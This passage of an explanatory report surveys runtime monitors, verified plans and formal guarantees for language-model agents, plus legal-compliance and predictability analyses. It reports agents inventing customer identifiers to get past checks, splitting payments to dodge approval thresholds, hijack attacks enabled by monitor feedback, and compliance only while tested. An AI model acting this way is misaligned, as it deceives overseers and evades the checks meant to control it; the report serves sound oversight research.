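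Ray did this with an agent that faced attempts to hijack it, with 949 runs per condition. Without a monitor, 4.7% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. A monitor using the 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell to 18%. A monitor using the 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls and barely affected task completion, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs, which was not a statistically significant improvement over having no monitor.

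Some attacks succeeded only because a monitor blocked the agent, which then took different actions that led to the attack. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, the stricter monitor prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. The more lenient monitor prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with it.

This feedback can't break the guarantee for an exact rule such as the cap, because the guarantee covers every sequence of proposals. But it does affect how useful the agent is. After the monitor blocks the $60 payment to supplier A, the agent might wait until tomorrow, pay $50 now and $10 later, or keep resubmitting the same payment all afternoon.

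*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a more severe case from an experiment with customer-service tasks. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked the direct route, the agents made up customer identifiers to get past the authentication checks. The survey calls the loss in completed tasks the "verifier tax". It gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because the evidence comes from a single study of two fairly small models.

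### Proving a plan before the agent acts

Giving the agent a permitted route to its goal before it starts can reduce the loss. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining a runtime monitor with a plan that software verifies before the agent calls any tool.

In Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, a language model writes the plan as a kind of flowchart. Each box is a stage of the task, and each arrow to another stage can involve a call to a tool, such as looking up a booking. An arrow can also have a guard, a condition on the information collected so far that must be true before the agent may follow it. They call this kind of flowchart a guarded transition system.

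Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. Under a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and it must first check that none of the flights has been flown. The model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, calculates its age, and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. Otherwise, the plan refuses the request. The plan is wrong because it never checks whether any of the flights has been flown.

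Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a language with an automatic program verifier, which tries to prove three things:

1. Every call meets the tool's stated requirements, for example that a refund is a positive amount.
2. The plan cannot get stuck. At every stage, whatever the tools have returned, the guard on at least one arrow is true.
3. Every path through the plan obeys the policy.

For the third proof, Soteria adds an imaginary logbook to the plan that records the order, inputs and result of each relevant call. The policy then becomes a requirement that every cancellation in the logbook has an earlier entry showing that the same reservation passed the check for flown flights. Dafny has to prove this at every point where the plan can end. In the example, the proof fails because the path to the cancellation has no such entry. Soteria sends the error back to the model, which can revise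 the plan up to eight times. The proof covers both branches of the plan, so nobody has to predict how old the booking will be.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria also has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. With the library, 65 of 68 plans for airline tasks passed verification within the attempt limit, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

Even a perfect plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. The language model carrying out the task receives the plan as a list of remaining steps but can still choose other tools, so Soteria also checks every proposed call with a runtime monitor. If the model tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason, and the model can then return to the plan. For high-stakes work, Soteria has a stricter mode that permits only the calls in a fully verified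 plan.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks, of which 50 were from an airline, 114 were from a retailer and 43 involved files, documents and computer terminals. They used four language models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared Soteria with three other safeguards and with no safeguard. With Soteria, every model completed or abandoned every task without a violation, which the paper reports as 100% conformance. No alternative exceeded 93% conformance with any model on any of the three sets of tasks.

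Soteria also raised the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative. On average, the success rate was 1.7 times as high. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, where success rose from 46.5% to 90.4%. Even with Soteria, no model completed more than 18.6% of the file and document tasks.

The researchers also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks:

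| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Plan verification added | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Runtime monitor added | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plan improved conformance only slightly, because the models did not always follow the plan. The monitor provided the guarantee, and it also improved success the most, because it let the models try again after a violation.

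Part of the gain in success has little to do with safety. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without a safeguard often gathered all the right information and then handed the customer to a human. It made the expected change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. A plan that named the next step solved this problem. The size of the gain is less certain than the conformance result. In five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and the best alternative 48%, with overlapping margins of error. Conformance was still 100% in all five runs.

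### What people checked by hand, and what conformance leaves out

Soteria's guarantee depends on formal rules that people had to check. A language model drafted the rules from the policy documents and tool descriptions. The researchers then reviewed each policy clause by clause, correcting the drafts and adding missing rules. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the retailer and 41 for the rest. The researchers also corrected errors they found while auditing the results.

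Conformance means that the agent's tool calls satisfied these rules and the tools' requirements. The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so a correctly built monitor should score 100%. That score is good evidence that the monitor works but no evidence that the rules are complete, and an overseer still has to ask whether they cover what matters. The researchers formalized only rules that a program can check against the record of tool calls. If the agent gives a customer a misleading answer in the chat, that record may not show it. An agent that does nothing useful can also conform perfectly, so the paper reports success separately.

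The guarantee also assumes that the tools work as described. If a cancellation tool returns a result that contradicts its description, Soteria stops the task, but by then the tool has already acted.

Rules that require an agent to follow one action with another have a weaker guarantee. In the file tasks, for example, the agent must read each file back after writing it. Before the agent starts, Soteria can prove that every successful path through the plan includes this step. But if the agent departs from the plan, the monitor can check for the missing step only at the end of the task, when it can report the omission but no longer prevent it. Ray found the same limit in the payment-and-confirmation rule. All the agents in Soteria's tests read their files back, but for this rule the perfect record partly reflects how the agents behaved rather than what Soteria guaranteed.

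Planning also affects cost. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the average cost of running GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents per task, because it wrote a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On the file tasks, which needed only one plan, it cut the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6 from 97 cents to 43 cents by preventing wasted steps.

### Other monitors

Dantas and colleagues describe runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. The systems they survey differ mainly in when they intervene and how much certainty they offer.

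AgentSpec most closely resembles the simple spending-cap monitor. Each of its rules specifies a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action. Checking a rule takes milliseconds. In its developers' tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. It was also one of the safeguards that He and colleagues compared with Soteria. They translated their own rules into AgentSpec's format, but its conformance on the airline tasks ranged from 62% to 86%, depending on the model. This is probably because the format cannot fully express rules that link several calls, such as one requiring a refund to match an earlier lookup.

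Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the language model is still writing its proposal. It translates rules about the order of actions into logic and uses an automatic solver to exclude any continuation that would break them, so the model has to write a permitted call instead. In tests on retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C avoided the verifier tax in these tests, probably because the agent always ended up with an action it was allowed to take.

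The survey gives its lowest certainty rating to the claim that such systems achieve 100% conformance, because only two studies supported it. Soteria's later results add a third study, although some of them come from the same kinds of retail and airline tasks. The rating applies to measured performance, not to the theorem that a correct monitor enforces its rules. It remains uncertain whether the software and the rules are correct.

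Some properties need several checks at different times. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single safeguard can cover everything an agent might do. In its example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. Software can compare the plan with the rules before the robot sets off, but only the robot's sensors can reveal that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and only a controller that runs while the robot moves can keep it from hitting someone. If each of these three checks succeeds with probability at least 99%, all three succeed together with probability at least 97%, even if their failures are related. The argument is strongest for robots. A spending cap needs only one check, because the payee, amount and date are all available when the agent proposes the payment.

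Other monitors estimate the probability of a future violation. ProbGuard records many runs of an agent and builds a Markov chain, a model that lists the agent's possible situations and the probability of moving from one to another. It raises an alarm when the probability of reaching a forbidden situation becomes too high. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. For household robots, it reduced unsafe behavior by 65% while the robots still completed 80% of their tasks.

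Koohestani's AgentGuard does something similar while the agent is running, updating its model after every action. In an example with an agent that repairs software, it estimates that after forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. It uses these probabilities to calculate the agent's chance of fixing the bug and the expected number of steps, so an operator can stop an agent that is repeating steps without making progress. Unlike a cap on payments, these monitors forecast what an agent will do, and their forecasts can be wrong when the agent enters a situation that the recorded runs did not contain.

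## When are verified properties not enough for an overseer?

A monitor enforces only the rules that someone has written down. A programmer can write a spending cap in a few lines of code, but nobody has a formula for "reasonable care". Even a precise rule can omit the harm that matters, or protect people only while some assumption about the world is true. An overseer with every relevant guarantee sometimes still needs to know what the agent is about to do.

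### From a spending cap to a traffic rule

A numerical mandate is the easiest kind of constraint to formalize, but it still requires a few decisions. Suppose the purchasing agent spends $900 in the morning, receives a $200 refund at noon and has a $250 bill to pay in the afternoon. Paying it would bring the day's total to $950 if refunds reduce the total, which is under the $1,000 cap, but to $1,150 if they don't. The finance director can state in one sentence whether refunds count, and a counter can then apply that rule to every payment.

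Traffic rules take more work. Engineers often write them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. German law, for example, generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, describe a system that checks a language model's driving decisions before a car carries them out. They express the rule as "always, if a vehicle is ahead, the gap exceeds the safe distance", and calculate the safe distance as follows:

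d = v²/(2b) + vt − u²/(2c)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *b* is how hard it can brake and *t* is its reaction time, while *u* is the speed of the vehicle ahead and *c* is how hard that vehicle can brake. The first two terms give the distance the car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the other vehicle covers while stopping. Suppose both are traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h). If the car brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.4 seconds and the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 75 + 12 − 45 = 42 meters.

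Temporal logic can also measure how well a car complies, as *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes in a survey of this work. In this example, a car that keeps a gap of 50 meters has 8 meters to spare, and an overseer could ask for a warning when the margin falls below 5 meters.

But the formula leaves out the word "generally". Westhofen and colleagues tried to handle such words while formalizing Germany's highway traffic rules with a carmaker and a law firm (in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). The lawyers could name some exceptions to the distance rule, such as driving in a convoy or setting off again in heavy traffic, but could not list them all. The team therefore wrote two versions of the rule, one to detect certain compliance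 and one to detect certain violations. A car that follows too closely at 5 meters per second, outside any convoy, fails the test for certain compliance. It isn't a certain violation either, because that test applies only above 10 meters per second, so a person has to judge this and other cases in between.

The team found more than 160 relevant rules and formalized 111 of them. Most of the others only defined terms. The team completely formalized 62% of the 111, while the rest depended on terms that it could define only in part or not at all. These terms were fewer than 60 of the more than 600, and about half of them were vague legal concepts.

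The underlying difficulty, which Westhofen and colleagues call the congruence problem, is that the system has to interpret each term as a legal expert would. For example, an engineer might train a car to recognize vehicles using only pictures of ordinary road traffic, while the lawyer's definition of a vehicle includes trams. The car could then keep a safe distance from every vehicle it recognizes and still drive too close to a tram.

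Language models can do some of the translation. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 20 rules that German courts had derived from the meaning of a solid white line. One rule forbids drivers to overtake in the oncoming lane on a road with such a line, so a correct translation must forbid this without forbidding all overtaking. The model translated 12 rules correctly when it worked from examples, and 15 when the prompt made it first identify who was doing what, describe the traffic scene and spell out the unstated facts.

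On another benchmark, Dantas and colleagues report that only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may do much better than GPT-4.1, which came out in 2025. Someone still has to check the translation, because a verifier can prove that an agent obeys a mistranslated rule.

A car can also be unable to obey two correctly written rules at once. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, a car approached an intersection at 7.7 meters per second behind another vehicle. It was going too fast to restore the required safe distance by braking gently, but another rule prohibited braking abruptly without a reason. No proposed maneuver satisfied both rules, so the system switched to an emergency plan and stopped the car. The designers had decided in advance that an emergency plan counts as a reason to brake. Without such a decision,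 a monitor that enforced both rules would have had to block every option.

### Asking an agent to read the law

Much of the law is too vague or too extensive to translate into code rule by rule. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents read it instead. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers coding a small, fixed set of laws into a machine, but language models can already reason about statutes and court decisions with some reliability. The paper urges developers to build agents that work for their users but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which break the law when doing so benefits the user and they expect to get away with it.

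The proposal gives priority to basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, and accepts that an agent may sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest for agents that replace government officials. Immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of punishment afterwards is a weak safeguard. They suggest that deploying such an agent should first require evidence that it follows the law.

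An agent built this way can consider far more rules than a runtime monitor, but its compliance depends on its own judgment. Like the language-model judges in Ray's tests, it will sometimes allow a violation and sometimes refuse something legal. The overseer therefore has only partial assurance, and may not know how often the agent will make these mistakes.

The agent also needs a way to deal with unclear law, such as predicting how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues note that some rules binding the government are unlikely to reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict. The agent would also have to ignore its own ability to influence the outcome. Otherwise it could conclude that an action is legal because it expects to bribe the judge or hide the evidence.

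Reasonable care is a good test of the idea, because so much of the law depends on it. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared how people and language models judge whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution. Legal scholars tend to think that the precaution's cost and effectiveness should matter most, but both human jurors and language models gave more weight to how common it was. A model may therefore be able to imitate a jury fairly well, though other studies found cases in which their judgments differed. Some workshop participants also doubted that an agent with superhuman abilities should be held to a human standard.

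Under one proposal from the workshop, an AI is unreasonable if it causes injuries at a higher rate than the overall rate for people and AI systems doing the same kind of work. For example, a delivery robot model that injures three people per million deliveries fails if the overall rate is two per million. This standard is precise, but it depends on a record of many deliveries, so a monitor can't use it to decide whether a robot should cross the street now.

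*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) raises two objections to the whole approach. The first is about whether an agent should follow the letter or the spirit of the law. When an action is prohibited, an agent that follows the letter may look for the closest alternative that the wording permits. Following the spirit requires working out what a law is for, which takes the kind of moral and social judgment that the proposal was supposed to avoid. The second is that an agent may obey the law only while being tested. Hernandez Delgado calls this performative compliance and recommends monitoring agents after deployment.

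The first objection seems overstated as a reason to reject the proposal. Courts also consider the purpose of a law, but within limits set by its text and earlier rulings, so the agent would have less to decide than if it chose its own values. The second objection is harder to answer, and it applies equally to agents trained to follow any other standard.

Strict obedience would cause its own problems. A car that never crosses a solid white line could wait for hours behind a broken-down truck. The workshop proceedings also warn that automatic compliance could give rarely enforced rules an effect that legislators never intended.

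Some laws depend on facts that are not in the trace. An agent that sends a customer an inflated bill may have made a mistake or tried to deceive the customer. Its actions could be identical in both cases, but fraud requires intent. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), lawyers cannot straightforwardly apply concepts such as intent to AI systems.

### A ban that compares cases

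A ban on discrimination is difficult for a different reason, which is that it concerns how one decision relates to others. Suppose an agent screens applications for rented apartments and rejects a man with a low income. This decision alone doesn't show whether the agent would have accepted a woman with the same income. A checker has to compare traces, as with the earlier requirement that an agent's choices reveal no secrets.

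Someone with a copy of the agent can test for sex discrimination by submitting the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex. If the agent makes random choices, the tester must repeat the test many times or give both runs the same random bits. The test may still miss discrimination that works through a proxy, such as a hobby or a first name, unless the tester changes the proxy too.

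Some laws also forbid rules that put a group at a disadvantage without mentioning that group. To investigate this, the overseer needs each group's acceptance rate. If the agent accepts 60 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men, the difference needs an explanation, even if no single rejection broke the law. According to the workshop proceedings, an agent could create such a difference while trying to obey the law. It might learn that men commit more violent crimes and refuse requests from men that it would accept from women.

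A monitor could enforce a numerical substitute for the ban, for example by stopping the agent when the acceptance rates for men and women differ by more than ten percentage points. This is a safety property of the combined record. But when the gap is close to the limit, the rule might let the agent reject the next applicant only if that applicant is a woman. The agent would then be treating people differently because of their sex, which the ban may also forbid.

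### How an agent can obey the rule and still cause harm

The outcome can be bad even when a rule is exact and the proof is correct. The simplest reason is that nobody wrote a rule against the harm. For example, a purchasing agent could stay within its budget by canceling the maintenance contract for the office elevator, and a monitor that checks only payments would not block the cancellation.

The company can add a rule about maintenance contracts, but some harms are hard to express as limits on actions. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves guarantees about the boundary through which an agent acts, and these hold regardless of what the agent is trying to do. The guarantees don't cover truthfulness or manipulation, because checking those means interpreting what the agent writes. For example, a boundary that lets the purchasing agent email only the suppliers on its list would not stop it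 from lying to them.

A specification can also be empty without anyone noticing. Suppose a rule forbids large payments labeled "supplier", but the company's software labels all such payments "vendor". A verifier can prove that the agent never breaks this rule because the rule never applies. *Containment Verification* reports a similar weakness in its own method, where the proof and all its other checks can succeed even though nothing monitors the running agent. It recommends an extra check that each safety condition can actually apply.

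False assumptions about the environment can also cause harm. The safe distance of 42 meters assumed that the vehicle ahead could brake at no more than 10 m/s². If it brakes at 12 m/s², it stops in 37.5 meters instead of 45, which makes the gap 7.5 meters too short. The car behind then hits it, even though the formula is correct and the car followed it.

For software agents, the most important assumption is often that every external effect passes through the verified boundary, as *Containment Verification* requires. If the purchasing agent can also use a web browser with a saved credit card, the cap on bank transfers does not limit its spending. Isolation can also fail if agents that are supposed to work separately find a way to communicate. Guarantees hold only under the conditions for which they were certified, so Bensalem and colleagues want a separate check that an agent is still operating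 under those conditions.

An agent can also satisfy a rule with false information, like the customer-service agents that made up customer identifiers. If a rule requires an invoice number for every payment, an agent under pressure to pay might invent one, so the monitor should look up the invoice in a database that the agent can't edit. An agent may not need to lie to get around a rule with a threshold. If payments over $500 require a manager's approval, the agent can pay an $800 bill in two installments of $400. The company can close this gap by adding up all payments on the same bill, but only if someone thinks to add that check.

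Agents that each obey their rules can still do harm together. If twelve offices each have an agent with a $1,000 spending cap, the agents can together overdraw a shared $5,000 account unless a single counter tracks their total spending. A joint rule is much harder to write for agents that belong to different companies and affect one another through prices. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that large numbers of capable agents could learn to get around the safeguards lawmakers designed to stop people and organizations from manipulating markets. Learning agents can also be vulnerable to manipulation as a group even when each is safe from it individually. Bensalem and colleagues list extending their guarantees to several agents as an open problem.

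### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how far better mathematics can close these gaps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving an AI system a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model that describes how the environment responds to the system's actions. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, assuming that the world model is right. For the purchasing agent, the world model might describe how the bank processes transfers, and the verifier would prove that no series of transfers exceeds the cap.

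Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model include all future effects that matter to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where feasible, they also ask that it err on the side of caution. For example, it could include everything another driver might do instead of predicting what the driver will do.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that developers would still have to convince people that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades, and that people should be very skeptical of promises that it will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

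Dickson said most advocates believed they could guarantee a 0% failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair, because the specification may allow a small probability of harm. For example, a developer could try to prove that the chance of a collision is below one in a million per trip. The reply corrects Dickson's description of the proposal but does not answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because the calculated probability will still be wrong if the world model underestimates how hard other cars can brake.

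Making the model more cautious helps only up to a point. If it includes everything other drivers could physically do, a truck might swerve into the car at any moment, and no trip can be proved safe. Lin and colleagues avoid this by guaranteeing safety only against behavior consistent with assumed traffic rules. That makes a proof possible, but the passengers then depend on other people obeying those rules.

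*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by advocates, drew further objections. One commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Nobody knows how to list everything a sentence might cause a person to do. Another commenter thought much of the program was in its infancy, but saw real promise in using AI to make ordinary software more secure.

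Progress up to 2026 fits that last assessment. Soteria and *Containment Verification* both obtained strong guarantees by limiting the agent to a well-defined set of actions. *Containment Verification* acknowledges that the reach of its method depends on how well people design this interface, not on the verifier's power. Easier and faster proofs will therefore help most where software already defines what an action is and what it does.

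World models that learn from data have made less progress toward guarantees. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that accurate predictions do not establish safety. An error in what the system observes, remembers or predicts can lead to an unsafe decision, and can persist when the system updates its model. Average accuracy can be especially misleading when an agent uses the model to choose among thousands of plans. If the model wrongly predicts excellent results for only a few of them, the agent will pick one of those few.

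The two sides mostly agree about software with a narrow interface. A bank, for example, can define a transfer exactly and controls the records that the monitor needs. The critics currently have the stronger case on agents that persuade people or act in open physical environments, because the advocates have not shown how to build an adequate world model.

### When the overseer needs to see the action

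If a rule is missing, one remedy is to show a person the exact action the agent plans to take. Suppose the purchasing agent is about to delete 4,000 old supplier records to save storage costs. It has permission to delete files, and no rule protects these records. A manager who reads the list might notice a contract that the company needs for a lawsuit. The manager would not learn this from an assurance that the agent will delete only files it has permission to delete.

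Requiring approval prevents harm only if the manager recognizes the harm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites warnings that keeping a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, and someone who approves 300 requests a day is unlikely to read them all carefully. The company can reduce the number by requiring approval only for irreversible actions. "No irreversible action without approval" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it, provided that someone has listed which actions are irreversible. The monitor then ensures that a person sees each listed action, but that person still has to decide whether to allow it.

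Agents that share a space may also need to know each other's actions. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, each with a guarantee that it will stop before hitting anything. Both could stay stopped indefinitely without violating that guarantee. To get past, each needs to know which side the other will take. A convention such as "always pass on the right" solves the problem by leaving each robot only one side to take.

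Without a convention or a message, an agent must allow for everything the others might do, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. In highway simulations, Lin and colleagues checked a car's maneuvers three seconds ahead when they used the most likely paths of other vehicles, but only 1.6 seconds ahead when they allowed for every path consistent with their assumptions.

Timing is a third reason to want a forecast. Suppose a bank transfer becomes final one minute after the agent sends it, and a fraud investigator needs ten minutes to examine and stop it. The investigator has to know about the transfer at least nine minutes before the agent sends it. The company could instead hold every transfer for ten minutes, and then nobody would need a forecast.

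*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quotes the view that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control. The transfer example suggests that this is true mainly where waiting is impossible or dangerous. A self-driving car on a highway can't pause for ten minutes while a passenger considers its next lane change. If it needs the passenger to take over, it has to warn them early enough for them to respond.

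An overseer can also limit how much an agent does between inspections. Bensalem and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope" that specifies how independently an agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before the next checkpoint. The envelope shrinks when conditions worsen. For example, a robot might normally work for an hour between checkpoints but only for five minutes when a sensor is unreliable. The overseer knows when it can next stop the robot, even without knowing the robot's next movement.

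### Sharing a region instead of a path

Drone operators use a similar compromise in shared airspace. Under F3548-21, a drone traffic management standard that ASTM International published in 2021, an operator declares an "operational intent" before a flight, made up of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. The drone should stay inside the blocks, but the operator does not have to announce its exact path through them.

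The operators' software exchanges these declarations and checks for blocks that overlap in both space and time. If it finds a conflict, an operator can choose another route or departure time before takeoff. If a drone leaves its blocks in flight, its status changes to "nonconforming" and the software alerts other operators nearby.

Each block works like a property, because a record of the drone's positions shows whether it stayed inside. Other operators can also use the block to plan around the drone, which they could not do if they knew only that the drone would obey aviation law.

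The smaller the blocks of airspace an operator reserves, the more it reveals about where its drone will be. Suppose a drone flies two kilometers in a straight line at 10 meters per second, which takes 200 seconds. The operator could reserve the entire corridor for 300 seconds, or it could divide the corridor into four 500-meter blocks and reserve each for 90 seconds around the time the drone passes through. The second plan would use only 30% as much airspace, measured as length multiplied by time, so other drones could fly sooner. But everyone would know roughly where the drone will be at each moment, and a gust of wind or a short delay would be more likely to put it outside its blocks.

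Other operators also need to know how reliable the declaration is. If the drone spends 95% of its flight inside the blocks, it is outside them for 10 of the 200 seconds, long enough to travel 100 meters. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far it strays and how much space the other operators leave.

A purchasing agent could make the same kind of declaration. Each Monday it might tell the company's treasurer that it will spend between $2,000 and $3,000 by Friday, without naming any suppliers. The treasurer could then keep enough cash in the account.

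## How much does a known property tell an adversary about the next action?

An adversary who learns that an agent has some property can rule out every trace that violates it. How much this helps depends on how many traces remain and how likely each one is. Entropy puts a number on the remaining uncertainty. If an outcome can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

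H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten independent tosses have 10 bits. An outcome the observer already knows has an entropy of zero. With N possible outcomes, entropy reaches its maximum of log₂ N bits when all of them are equally likely. The purchasing agent that picks supplier A with probability 0.7 and supplier B with probability 0.3 leaves an observer with 0.88 bits of uncertainty each morning.

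An adversary learns very little from a rule that excludes only unlikely traces. If a fraudster already thought the agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying a stranger, learning about the approved list barely changes what the fraudster expects, even though the list excludes millions of possible payees.

Learning a rule can even make an observer less certain. Suppose a seller is 90% sure that the next paper order will go to supplier A, and splits the remaining 10% equally among eight other suppliers. The entropy is about 0.77 bits. If the seller then learns that a new rule forbids buying from A, the other eight become equally likely and the entropy rises to 3 bits.

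### Five inspections in ten days

Suppose a customs agency has an agent decide each morning whether to search the trucks at a small border crossing. The agency requires it to search on exactly five of the next ten days.

Without the rule there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible schedules, and if all are equally likely, the entropy is 10 bits. The rule leaves 252 schedules, the number of ways to choose five days out of ten. If these are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 252, or about 7.98 bits, so knowing the rule reduces the adversary's uncertainty by about 2 bits. An inspector could reasonably make them equally likely, since von Stengel (2014) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games* that this is the best strategy against a violator who watches and counts the inspections, provided that getting caught ends the violations but brings no further penalty.

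Most of the loss comes on the later days. On the first morning the chance of an inspection is one half, so the observer has a full bit of uncertainty. After that, the chance equals the number of inspections left divided by the number of days left. If the agent inspects on both of the first two days, for example, the chance on the third is 3 in 8. The observer has 0.56 bits of uncertainty on average on the ninth morning and none on the tenth, because anyone who has kept count knows by then whether an inspection is left.

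The observer's best strategy is to predict whichever kind of day has more left, and to guess when the two are equal. Blackwell and Hodges (1957), in *Design for the Control of Selection Bias*, studied the same problem in experiments that compare two treatments. Luo (2026), in *Extremal expectations in card guessing with partial feedback*, gives a formula for the average number of correct guesses when there are *m* days of each kind:

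m + ½ × (4ᵐ ÷ C(2m, m) − 1)

Here C(2m, m) is the number of possible schedules. With five days of each kind, the formula gives 5 + ½ × (1,024 ÷ 252 − 1), or about 6.53 days out of ten guessed correctly on average. Without the rule, no strategy would average more than five.

The formula follows from how the larger of two numbers, the inspections left and the inspection-free days left, changes from day to day. This larger number starts at 5 and ends at 0. On days that begin with the two numbers different, it falls by one if the observer guesses right and otherwise stays the same. It also stays the same on days that begin with them equal. So in every schedule the observer makes exactly five correct guesses on days when the numbers differ. On average, the numbers are equal on about 3.06 days, and the observer gets half of those right by chance.

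*On Card guessing with two types of cards* (Kuba and Panholzer, 2023) also separates out the guesses that are certain to be right because only one type of card is left. Here, these are guesses about the days at the end of a schedule, when only inspection days or only days without inspections remain. The paper's formula gives an average of 1.67 such days per schedule. In 140 of the 252 schedules, only the last day is certain. In two schedules, the agent inspects on all of the first five days or on none of them, so the observer knows the whole second half in advance.

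### What a looser rule costs

The agency could drop the rule and have the agent toss a fair coin every morning to decide whether to inspect. This would remove the leak, because past days would not help an adversary predict the next one. But the agent would have a 5.5% chance of making fewer than three inspections in the ten days, and only a 25% chance of making exactly five.

Researchers who run clinical trials face the same choice. They usually want equal numbers of patients on each treatment, but a doctor who can guess the next assignment might enroll a patient who seems well suited to it, which would bias the comparison. Berger, Bour and colleagues (2021), in *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials*, describe several compromises between balance and unpredictability. Applied to the border crossing, some of them would work out as follows:

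| Rule | Inspections in ten days | Entropy | Correct guesses, on average | Days the observer is certain about, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin every day | 0 to 10 | 10 bits | 5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin, unless one kind of day leads by three; then choose the other kind | 4 to 6 | 8.78 bits | 5.61 | 1.22 |
| Toss a coin until there have been five days of one kind; then fill in the rest | 5 | 7.54 bits | 6.23 | 2.46 |
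| Make all 252 schedules equally likely | 5 | 7.98 bits | 6.53 | 1.67 |
| Inspect on one day of every pair, and toss a coin for which | 5 | 5 bits | 7.5 | 5 |

Accepting four to six inspections instead of exactly five removes most of the observer's advantage. The third and fourth rules guarantee the same property and allow the same 252 schedules, but with different probabilities. The third has lower entropy and more days on which the observer can be certain of the outcome. Yet the observer makes fewer correct guesses against it, because the chance of an inspection is 50% on every day before the quota fills. Which rule is more predictable therefore depends on what the observer is trying to do.

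Many trials use something like the last rule, usually with larger blocks. In a block of four patients, two get each treatment. After the first patient, the second gets the other treatment with probability two thirds, and after the third, the fourth patient's treatment is certain. One treatment is ahead by one patient in both cases, and the two probabilities average to 83%, the figure *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials* reports for a lead of one. If one treatment is ahead by two, the next assignment is certain.

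*Does randomization matter in rare disease clinical trials* discusses a muscular dystrophy trial that assigned 220 patients in 55 such blocks. Someone who knew the block size and could see every earlier assignment could have predicted about 73 of the 220 assignments with certainty. The trial gave its control group a placebo, which makes earlier assignments harder to see.

### Adding requirements to a robot's task

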